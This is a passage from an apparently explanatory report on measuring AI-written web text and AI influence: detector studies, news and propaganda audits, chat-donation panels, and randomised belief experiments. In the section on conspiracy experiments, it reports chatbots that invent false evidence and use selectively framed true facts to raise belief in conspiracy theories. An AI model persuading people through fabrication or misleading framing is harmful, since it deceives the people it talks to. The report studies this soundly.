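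The narrow interval around 23.6 per cent deserves less trust than the pattern. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2021, there may be more AI text, or human writing may have changed since the detector was trained, so that it now wrongly flags more of it. We can't tell which from the flags alone. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, all 15 versions of the model with a time trend gave between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent. But in a pilot that let the specificity keep drifting, the final level ranged from 9 to 22 per cent, depending on how much drift the team allowed. They rightly describe the level as conditional on their assumption, but more people will see the abstract's "nearly 25%" than the appendix.

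The second detector, Binoculars, also helped less than the design suggests. It did little better than guessing on real web pages. In the latest crawls it flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the headline figure depends mostly on Open Pangram.

### Ten per cent, thirty-five per cent, or a quarter

Two months earlier, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gave a much lower figure. Pew, an American research organisation, ran Open Pangram on 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. Open Pangram flagged 10 per cent of all pages in the July 2026 snapshot, and 35 per cent of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch.

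The 10 per cent figure is lower than the 35 per cent one because it covers pages of all ages, not just recent ones. A page from 2015 can't contain ChatGPT's prose unless somebody has revised it. However, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carried a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset. They may well include a larger share of news articles and blog posts than the web as a whole.

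The disagreement with Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain, and larger than it looks. Pew Research Center sampled only English pages, so the fair comparison is between 10 per cent and about 33 per cent. Both figures come from the same archive and the same open detector.

Part of the difference comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, where they estimate AI text is about half as common as on long pages. They calculate that without this filter their detector would have flagged 13 to 19 per cent of English pages. They say this range "brackets" the Pew figure, but the Pew figure is 10 per cent, which is below the range.

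The results also depend on the score at which a page is counted as AI-written. Pew Research Center used a cut-off of 0.2, chosen to match the results of the commercial detector Pangram 3.3. At that cut-off, Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, against 4.5 per cent of old English-only pages in the other study. The stricter cut-off probably also missed more AI text, although the two teams extracted the text from the pages differently too.

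Pew Research Center did not correct for detector errors, but this probably explains only a little of the gap. If the detector's specificity was 0.99 and its sensitivity 0.72, as on the labelled collection that Visokay and colleagues used, the correction would raise the estimate from 10 per cent to about 12.7 per cent. Sensitivity may have been lower at the stricter cut-off, which would raise the estimate further.

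A figure for the percentage of the web that is AI-written therefore means little unless readers know which pages were counted. Both studies found that the share is rising and is far higher on .com pages than on .edu or .gov pages. False alarms from Open Pangram are unlikely to explain the rise, because Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram 3.3, which flagged very little before ChatGPT and showed a steady increase afterwards. The two detectors agreed on 96 per cent of pages, but because most pages are human-written, they would have agreed on about 90 per cent even if each had kept its flagging rate and chosen pages at random.

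### Whole websites and newspapers

Another way to limit the effect of a detector's mistakes is to judge whole sites. If 5 per cent of sites consisted mostly of machine-written text, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other sites would be wrong in about one in six of the cases it flagged, even if it missed none. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and classified the site by the spread of its scores, so that mistakes on single pages had little effect on the result. In tests, the method mislabelled 0.12 per cent of human-written sites and missed about 2 per cent of machine-written ones.

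Among sites grouped by the date of their earliest archived page in the sample, the measured share that were mostly machine-written rose from 2.0 per cent in late 2022 to 25.0 per cent in early 2025, but was 20.9 per cent for January to July 2026. It seems unlikely that website owners were giving up on AI. In September 2026 He and Govindan built 67 new sites with the AI tool of Wix, a website company, and their method flagged none of them. It also missed sites that they made with several of the newest language models. Because of these misses, they treat their figures as lower bounds. A researcher who kept using the detector's 2025 error rates would have reported that AI text was declining.

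News articles are easier to date than most pages. In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed over 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted one as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors agreed. The share of AI-written articles in local outlets rose about tenfold after ChatGPT's release. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated. The team read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI.

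Russell and colleagues also checked some of the articles for accuracy by hand. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated, and in 5 of 100 that it had labelled human-written. AI use is more common in small papers and on some subjects, and these articles may have more errors anyway, but their error rates would have to be very much higher to explain an eightfold gap.

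### Six fears about what AI text does to the web

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors on that scale across the web as AI text spread, and found no sign of them. The study used the Internet Archive to sample English pages by the month in which it first saved them, for 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, with at most one page per website in each month. Pangram classified about 35 per cent of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, a figure the study did not correct for Pangram's classification errors. The Pew figure for dated pages is the same, but it covers all pages dated since ChatGPT's launch, in a snapshot from a year later.

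The team then asked roughly 300 American adults whether they shared each of six common fears about AI text. For each fear, the team chose a measure it could compute for every monthly sample and tested whether that measure rose or fell with the AI share.

| Fear | Signal in each month's pages | Respondents who agreed | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas and viewpoints | Average similarity of meaning between pairs of pages | 60.9% | 0.47 | 0.004 |
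| More factual errors | Share of checked claims that evidence refutes | 75.1% | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Artificially cheerful writing | Share of pages with a positive tone | 72.0% | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | 69.9% | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Longer text with less in it | How far a file-compression program can shrink the text | 60.7% | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| One uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences between pages | 83.0% | 0.24 | 0.17 |

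The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated. The team counted a correlation as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. Of the six signals, only similarity of meaning and positive tone met this threshold. The rate of factual errors did not, although three-quarters of respondents believed that errors were becoming more frequent.

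The similarity measure turns each page into an embedding, the kind of number list that Anthropic's Clio also uses to group conversations. It then takes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are mostly unrelated. The average was 0.070 between pairs of AI pages, about a third higher than the 0.053 between pairs of other pages. Both averages are close to zero, as one would expect of pages picked at random from the whole web.

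This probably doesn't measure a loss of viewpoints. Two pages that disagree about whether eye drops keep for four weeks or six would have almost identical embeddings, while two pages that share an outlook but cover different topics would score as far apart. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 25 measures of similarity between AI answers and found that embeddings of whole answers only partly capture content and hardly capture form. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes a measure closer to this concern, "logical diversity", which assesses the variety of opinions in a set of texts using models that classify whether one statement supports or contradicts another.

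The kinds of site in the sample may also explain some of the contrast. The average score for positive tone was 0.70 on AI pages and 0.34 on the rest. He and Govindan found that about 80 per cent of mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample had a clear financial motive, against 60 per cent of other sites. Commercial sites, such as those of plumbers, tend to be cheerful and much alike whoever writes them. Comparing AI and human pages within the same trade would show how much of the difference remains.

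A more basic weakness is that the test uses only 33 monthly points, and the AI share rose over most of the period, so anything else that rose in those years would correlate with it. Writing can also change for reasons unrelated to language models. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages in scientific English had faded most before modern language models arrived, around the time that machine translation improved. Writing doesn't always become more uniform, either. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that vocabulary widened in the papers of a large computing conference. Dolezal and colleagues correlated monthly levels, but a harder test would correlate the changes from one month to the next, or follow individual sites before and after they switched to AI. The standard p-values also treat each month as independent evidence, which overstates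 the strength of the evidence when neighbouring months resemble each other.

Running six tests is less of a problem. If all six fears were groundless and the tests independent, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level. The usual correction divides the threshold by six, to 0.008, and both positive findings have p-values below that.

The negative findings are weaker than they look. With 33 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the 0.24 for style doesn't rule out a link. The test for factual errors was even less likely to detect an effect. A language model picked up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid annotators each looked for evidence on the claims from five pages, which comes to at most about 38 claims a month. If 10 per cent of claims on human pages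 and 20 per cent on AI pages were false, the overall error rate would have risen from 10 to 13.5 per cent as the AI share rose from nothing to 35 per cent. Chance alone would have moved each month's figure by about five points in either direction, so the study would probably have missed a doubling of errors on AI pages.

The annotators could also mark a claim as lacking enough evidence, and the error rate did not include those claims. A fabricated quotation from a local shopkeeper would usually fall into this category, because no reliable source contradicts it. Russell and colleagues counted made-up material as errors, which may be one reason they found so many more errors in AI articles.

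The respondents may still have been right. The statement they saw was about "encountering" false information more often, which can happen even if the average new web page hasn't changed, for instance if search engines or social media show people less accurate pages.

### Who read it and who wrote it

Like the count of edits to the German wiki, prevalence doesn't measure how many people read a page. The PageRank tiers suggest that someone who followed links at random would spend more time on central sites and so meet a smaller share of AI text than 23.6 per cent. But people mostly reach pages through searches, apps and messages from friends. In 2025, He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing, and 13.6 per cent of the sites they could classify in its results were mostly machine-written. This is closer to what people see, but it doesn't show what they clicked on or believed.

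These studies would miss nearly all of the glaucoma charity agent's influence. Its private answers are not on the public web, and most forum posts are too short for the detectors. The guide might well count as human-written, because the agent wrote only one sentence of it, and so might the pharmacy's reworded blog post. The studies would also count AI-written pages that contain no errors.

A detector cannot identify the system that wrote a page either. Watermarks could help. In one common design, software uses a secret key to split the model's vocabulary in half before each word, differently each time, and nudges the model towards one half. Anyone with the key can later count the favoured words. About half the words in human writing should be favoured, and the probability of finding 130 in a 200-word text by chance is well under one in 10,000. Short texts provide weaker evidence. "Once opened,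 the drops keep for six weeks" has only eight words, and even if all eight were favoured, the same would happen by chance in one out of 256 human sentences of that length.

A simple watermark shows only that a text came from some watermarked model. *PURA* (2026) proposes a "multi-bit" watermark, which also encodes who generated the text, when, and with which version of the model. If such a watermark survived on a web page, an investigator could ask the operator for the matching action log and see what the agent had read before it wrote the page. But giving each of a million agents a separate number takes 20 bits, and a watermark generally needs more text to encode more bits.

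Watermarking also depends on cooperation, because people who run a downloadable model can leave the watermark out, and rewording a text weakens or removes it. Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks "easily circumvented". A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a human wrote the page, and a count of watermarked pages would give only a lower bound on the number written by AI.

A provenance mark is a signed statement that travels with a file and records where it came from. Anyone can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for such marks. Dolezal and colleagues suggest using something similar to vouch for human writing, because detectors may not stay reliable. But the mark is attached to the file, so like other identifiers it is lost when someone copies the text into a forum.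 People can also sign text that an AI wrote for them.

If the clinic reprinted the charity's guide word for word, a watermark might identify the agent's longer passages, but an ordinary web search for the same words would find them too. Neither a watermark nor a signature would reveal the mistake, because the sentence would carry the same mark whether the figure in it was four weeks or six.

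## Audits and panels that show what information reaches people

Studies of AI's influence omit exposure, meaning what information reaches people, more often than any other step in the process, because samples of web pages don't show who read them and private answers leave no public record. Outside researchers study exposure through audits and panels. In an audit, they ask AI systems a fixed set of questions and grade the answers. In a panel study, volunteers share records of what they browsed or asked a chatbot.

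### How an audit works

The choice of questions largely determines what an audit can find. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a large audit with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The audit's 30 core questions came from what audiences typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The team ignored difficulty and preferred questions about topics that most of the 22 participating broadcasters had covered. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, instead starts with false claims that are already spreading.

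The language of the prompts can change the results a good deal. NewsGuard put ten false pro-China claims to 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin, and concluded that Mandarin speakers were far more likely to be given the false version. English can also do worse than the local language. Euronews (2025) reported a test by the newspaper Les Echos in which the French company Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about France 58 per cent of the time in English and 31 per cent in French.

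Chatbots also choose their words partly at random. If one says "six weeks" in three runs out of ten, an auditor who asks once will see either a perfect answer or a wrong one. This randomness averages out across many questions, but one run is weak evidence of how the chatbot usually answers any one question. NewsGuard adds in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that answers vary with the date, the user's location and subscription, earlier conversations and updates to the model. It does not expect anyone who repeats an audit months later to get the same results.

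Graders then need criteria for judging the answers. The EBU's 271 journalists rated answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting. An accuracy issue counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

Two graders may apply the same rule differently, and some of their agreement will be luck. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

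kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used kappa to check a language model that sorted health questions by type. The model and a human agreed on 82 of 100 messages, compared with 17 expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.65 / 0.83, or 0.78, which is good. The EBU relied on briefings, worked examples and a second check by each broadcaster's project team. That check focused mainly on significant issues the journalists had marked, so it was better at removing false alarms than at finding problems they had missed.

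The journalists found a significant issue in 45 per cent of 2,709 answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31 per cent of answers and included answers with no sources. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20 per cent, so the 45 per cent figure should not be read as the share of answers that were false. Google's Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly over sourcing, compared with about 34 per cent for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity together.

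The BBC had run an earlier audit, and the share of answers to its questions with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds. Some of this fall may reflect easier questions. Coordinating 22 broadcasters in the second round meant setting the questions further ahead, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants handle badly. The second round's answers all date from May and June 2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o. When the EBU called for new AI rules in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45 per cent figure.

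The EBU's audit did not grade what users of AI assistants would have found through an ordinary search, so it cannot show whether assistants have made the information people get worse. Its graders also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences.

### Chatbots, search engines and foreign propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did make that comparison. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One narrative claimed that Ukraine, rather than Russia, had shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. For each narrative, the team wrote two questions in English, a neutral one (did this happen?) and one that assumed the falsehood was true (why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?).

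In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the web. NPR put the same questions to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and collected the ordinary links and any AI summaries above them. Yandex rarely produced summaries, so NPR left those out.

NPR checked whether each AI answer challenged the false claim at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none counted as a complete failure, and any other was "muddled". The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. AI summaries did so less often, but still in a majority of cases. Google's summaries mostly debunked the claims, Bing's mostly didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

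To compare chatbots and AI summaries with ordinary search, NPR counted only the worst outcome, in which nothing challenged the falsehood. This happened less often with chatbots than with pages of search links, and more often with AI summaries. Chatbots and summaries cited state-controlled or state-aligned media at rates broadly similar to those in the search links.

This result is encouraging about chatbots, and somewhat surprising given how much people have worried about governments "poisoning" their answers. The two kinds of failure are not quite comparable, though, because a search page passed if it had one relevant link that did not simply repeat the falsehood, even if the other links did and the user clicked one of those. That rule favored search engines, which makes the chatbots' lead more impressive.

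The differences between products are less certain. With thirty answers, a single chatbot's debunking rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and more if a chatbot that fails one of the two questions about a narrative tends to fail the other. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 summaries.

A grade for a whole answer can also fail to reflect what a reader takes in. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Meta AI did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR called such answers muddled, but anyone who stopped after two paragraphs would have read only the falsehood.

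Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use, and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. Google also said it had already updated some of the answers, and after NPR sent Microsoft the failed queries, they stopped producing summaries. Companies can fix the answers to an audit's published questions without improving much else, so a later audit needs new questions.

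### From a hard test to an everyday error rate

Google's point about rarity is correct, as far as it goes. People ask some kinds of question far more often than others, and the error rate they meet depends on the mix:

everyday error rate = sum, over all kinds of question, of (share of questions × error rate for that kind)

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study provides realistic numbers for health. An AI judge scored ChatGPT's answers in real conversations from 1 to 7, and the researchers called a conversation high-risk if any answer scored 3 or less. Across four countries, 8 to 12 per cent of conversations about general information were high-risk, compared with 33 to 48 per cent of those about symptoms or existing conditions. The table uses round rates from those ranges, and its shares are close to the study's figures for India. The 15 per cent for other conversations is an assumption.

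| Kind of health conversation | Share of conversations | High-risk rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 31% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| Symptoms and conditions | 30% | 40% | 12.0 points |
| Everything else | 39% | 15% | 5.9 points |
| All | 100% | | 21.0% |

An auditor who asked only about symptoms and conditions would report 40 per cent, nearly twice the rate users encounter overall. The mix of questions also differs between services. If 80 per cent of the glaucoma charity's patients wanted general information and the rest were split evenly between the other two rows, the same chatbot would have a rate of 13.5 per cent.

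The gap is much wider for propaganda. Suppose one question in a thousand concerns a false narrative of the kind NPR tested, and a chatbot fails to debunk a quarter of these and gets 5 per cent of the other questions wrong. Its everyday error rate is 5.02 per cent. Halving its failures on propaganda would lower that only to 5.01 per cent, though the improvement might matter a lot in the week before an election.

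Turning NPR's result into an everyday rate for news would require knowing how often people ask about propaganda and having a fair sample of questions of each kind. NewsGuard's stories are not a fair sample, because it picked them for being false. The EBU's questions are closer to ordinary use, but the share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing still ranged from 9 per cent, for how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup, to 48 per cent, for whether Trump was starting a trade war. The 45 per cent average weights every question equally, regardless of how many people asked it.

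Audits also tend to start each question in a fresh chat, as the EBU's did, so a fixed list of questions can't reveal risks that depend on a user's history. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their judge a profile of each person, built from earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because exercise that suits most people can injure someone who has just had surgery.

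### What people do after a search

Panels can directly measure users' potential exposure, which none of the audits can do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 American adults who let an app record the addresses of the web pages they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches, and 18 per cent of these produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts on some results pages. During the month, 58 per cent of the panel made at least one search that produced one.

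People clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1 per cent of visits. They also stopped browsing altogether more often after visiting pages with a summary (26 per cent of visits) than pages without one (16 per cent).

The summaries may not have caused all of this. Google showed one for 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more but 8 per cent of searches of one or two words. Somebody who types a long question about eye drops may want only one fact and so be less likely to click, even without a summary, than somebody who types "facebook" to get to Facebook. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data with a statistical model that allowed for the length and form of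 the search and each person's general tendency to click. The differences remained, but the researchers still make no causal claim.

The app recorded web addresses but not what appeared on people's screens, so Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries. Google's results may have changed by then. Some searches were probably put in the wrong group, which would make searches with and without summaries look more alike than they were. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google doesn't publish the criteria for when a summary appears, so researchers have no simple way to work out which searches originally showed one. The data also can't show whether anyone read the summary.

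Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided both problems by running an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a Chrome extension, and randomly assigned them to groups. One group used Google as usual. For another, the extension removed the AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The extension sent a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode, but many people in that group dropped out or bypassed the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat its results as exploratory.

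Google tried to show a summary for about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, while people for whom the extension had hidden it averaged 0.61. The summaries therefore cut clicks by about 38 per cent, and they raised the share of searches with no clicks by 33 per cent. On searches that produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. According to PPC Land, a revision in June 2026 put the fall in clicks at 39.8 per cent and the rise in searches with no clicks at 34.5 per cent.

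This is strong evidence that the summaries replace visits to other sites. The lost clicks don't seem to have been worthless, because in an article for ProMarket the researchers report that people who clicked spent as long on the sites, and left immediately as often, with or without summaries. Removing the summaries also didn't change how satisfied people were with their searches, though a patient who reads "six weeks" in a summary and looks no further may be satisfied even if the figure is wrong.

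The participants were paid volunteers whose only browser was Chrome. In the previous 20 days, they had to have visited Google at least ten times and at least 25 different sites. The results therefore apply best to active desktop users. Each person also took part for only two weeks, which is too short to lose the habit of visiting a favourite site.

### Conversations that people hand over

A browsing record shows that somebody opened ChatGPT, but not what they read there, so researchers ask users to download their chat history and donate it.

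For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people in the United States and four European countries. The participants obtained their data under European privacy law. The conversations took place before anyone asked for them, so the users were not writing with a researcher in mind. Health was the most common topic, at about 10 per cent.

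Karnam and colleagues also found that users followed a direction ChatGPT had proposed in 18 per cent of exchanges. The share of conversations in which this happened at least once rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent over the period studied, mostly after the release of GPT-4o. People increasingly read answers to questions they had not thought of asking, and an audit that grades one reply to one question does not test those answers.

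Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a larger panel, in which 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health. In each country, 21 to 26 per cent of the health conversations were high-risk. An audit can estimate the risk per question but not how it accumulates for one person. The researchers could measure this because the donated histories were complete, and they found that 52 to 62 per cent of users in each country had received at least one high-risk answer.

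"High-risk" is an AI judge's opinion of the advice, and the study did not observe whether anyone followed the advice or came to harm. The study found that the high-risk rate rose with each generation of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. This could have happened without the models getting worse, because users may have brought newer models harder questions. Karnam and colleagues found in their own panel that people moved towards more sensitive topics over time. Scoring each conversation by its worst answer also makes long conversations look riskier. Putting the same donated questions to old and new models would help to separate these explanations.

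Donors do not represent the general public. Karnam and colleagues required donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and recruited them through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Sixty per cent of the donors said they preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. Only four of the 300 were 65 or older, which is a serious gap for research on glaucoma because the disease is more common in older people.

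It is harder to tell whether donors differ from similar users who refuse. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) invited 767 established ChatGPT users to also donate their histories on Prolific. The 425 who did so reported using ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who didn't. But these people were already taking part in research, so the comparison is weak evidence about those who would never have joined. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found clearer differences among users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Compared with those who declined, the 237 users who donated their chats tended to have used chatbots for longer and to disclose more about themselves, but they used them less intensively and reported lower well-being. The study corrected for these differences with a model of who donates, but the correction is less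 dependable for traits the study didn't measure.

Donated chat histories are incomplete. The Character.AI study let people remove sensitive passages before donating, and those passages may have mattered most. A ChatGPT history leaves out what the person asked other chatbots, what they read in search summaries and any conversations they had already deleted. It also leaves out what they did afterwards, such as whether they acted on an answer.

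Panels are too small for a narrow topic. If one adult in 100 has glaucoma, a representative panel of 1,000 would include about ten patients, and perhaps none of them would have asked the charity anything. The charity would learn more from an audit in which it asked each of the main chatbots the question about storage 50 times, in the words its patients use. That would show which chatbots had picked up the wrong figure. To estimate how many people had received it, the charity would still need to know how often people ask.

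The best use of a panel may be to supply the questions for an audit. Pew Research Center did something similar when it reran its panel's searches. Researchers could likewise rerun donated questions, asking each one several times on current models with the earlier conversation included. Real use would then determine how much each question counts, while the grades would come from a test that others could repeat. Getting access to these conversations, which depends partly on legal rights, would become the main obstacle.

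### When an agent does the reading

All of these methods assume that a person sees a page, a summary or an answer. An agent that researches a question for its user may open 40 pages and return three sentences. *Reckoning with AI Agents* (Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert), an account of a symposium at Oxford, describes a possible future in which much of the internet exists mainly for agents that read, write and act for people.

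Website statistics would then be less useful for measuring exposure. The charity's server might count an agent's visit as a patient's. If the agent ran on a company's computers, the patient's browser would have no record of the visit, so a panel like Pew Research Center's would miss it.

The agent's action log would list the pages it opened, but not which ones shaped the answer. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a falsehood than in answers where it succeeded. Those sources may have misled Claude, or the hardest stories may have had little reliable coverage, which made both state-aligned sources and failures more likely. An operator could find out by running the agent again without the suspect pages.

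In interviews summarised by Digital Content Next, many chatbot users assumed that cited sources guaranteed accuracy and rarely opened them. But the cited pages did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to work at Washington University in St. Louis described by NPR. People who read only an agent's short summary also have to rely on the agent to detect problems they might have noticed on the page itself, such as that it is ten years old or is selling something.

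An agent's user may not see the three sentences. Suppose a patient asks a personal assistant agent to manage repeat prescriptions. The agent reads the charity's guide, sets a reminder to replace the eye drops every six weeks, and reports that it has finished. The patient then uses stale drops for two weeks out of every six, without having read or believed that they keep for six weeks.

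## Randomised experiments on what people believe

Audits and panels measure only what people read. To learn what people came to believe, researchers have to ask them. Nobody can observe what those people would have believed without the AI agents, but a randomised experiment provides a good substitute.

Suppose the glaucoma charity tossed a coin for each of 2,000 patients and gave its agent only to those who got heads. Because the toss doesn't depend on anything about the patient, both groups would have roughly the same mix of careful readers, forum users and people who still own an old leaflet. The average beliefs in the tails group would then be a fair estimate of what the heads group would have believed without the agent.

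The two groups would still differ a little by luck. The standard error measures how much:

standard error = SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. In about 95 per cent of experiments, the estimate falls within two standard errors of the true effect. Researchers also express effects in SDs so that they can compare studies with different questionnaires.

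Some patients in the heads group would never open the agent. Dropping them would spoil the comparison, because the charity couldn't identify the patients in the tails group who would also have ignored it. Researchers therefore usually compare the full groups as assigned, whether or not each person received the treatment, and call the result the intention-to-treat effect.

Random assignment does not help researchers decide what to measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries cut the time that clinicians spend on documentation. The trial would show that the summaries save time, but they could still leave out something that matters to the patient. Similarly, an experiment can show that a chatbot changed people's minds without showing whether their beliefs became more accurate.

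### A chatbot for each side of a conspiracy theory

Most experiments on AI and belief ask people the same question before and after a single conversation. Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran four such experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The team randomly assigned those who answered between 25 and 75 to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory, then asked them to rate their belief again. In three of the experiments, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence.

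The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models of the time. Three of them shifted people's beliefs substantially in both directions.

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82.1% |

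The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracies. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of those conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

In an earlier experiment, Costello and colleagues told an older model, GPT-4o, to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it started presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it increased belief only 64 per cent as much as it did without the instruction. The instruction did not reduce its ability to argue against a theory.

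That 64 per cent comes from comparing two experiments with separately recruited participants. People weren't randomly assigned between the two, so differences between the groups could have affected the figure. Those given the truthful version were about eleven years younger on average. This age gap probably matters little, since age didn't predict how much people's beliefs changed in any of the experiments.

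Accurate statements could still mislead people. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations raised belief by about 11 points. In the experiment with the truthfulness instruction, the most accurate quarter raised it by about 5 points. A chatbot can mislead this way by mentioning only the suspicious facts, or by putting two true facts side by side so that they seem connected. The charity's nurse, who checks the agent's answers against its sources one statement at a time, would find little wrong with such a conversation.

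None of the four experiments had a group that talked to no chatbot, or to a chatbot about something else. The table therefore shows how beliefs changed from before the conversation to after it, and only the gap between the two groups is a randomised comparison. For Claude, that gap is 23.2 + 17.1 = 40.3 points. If people who spend ten minutes thinking about a conspiracy theory tend to become 3 points more sceptical anyway, Claude would really have raised belief by 26.2 points and lowered it by 14.1, but the gap would still be 40.3. It is therefore certain that these chatbots can move beliefs, but less certain that they promote a falsehood as effectively as they refute one.

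Everyone who had talked to a pro-conspiracy chatbot then read a warning that it might have lied. They also talked to a second chatbot, which rebutted the false claims. After this correction, they believed the theory less, on average, than they had at the start. Because all of them received the correction, the experiments can't show how long a false belief would have lasted without it, and few ethics committees would allow a study that left false beliefs uncorrected.

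Costello and colleagues also studied what people might publish. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against their theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to post in favour rose by about 9 points, which could have been chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. However, the experiment measured only stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than actual posts.

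### Influence without an argument

The charity's agent has no instruction to persuade anyone, and neither do most others. Several experiments have tested subtler kinds of influence.

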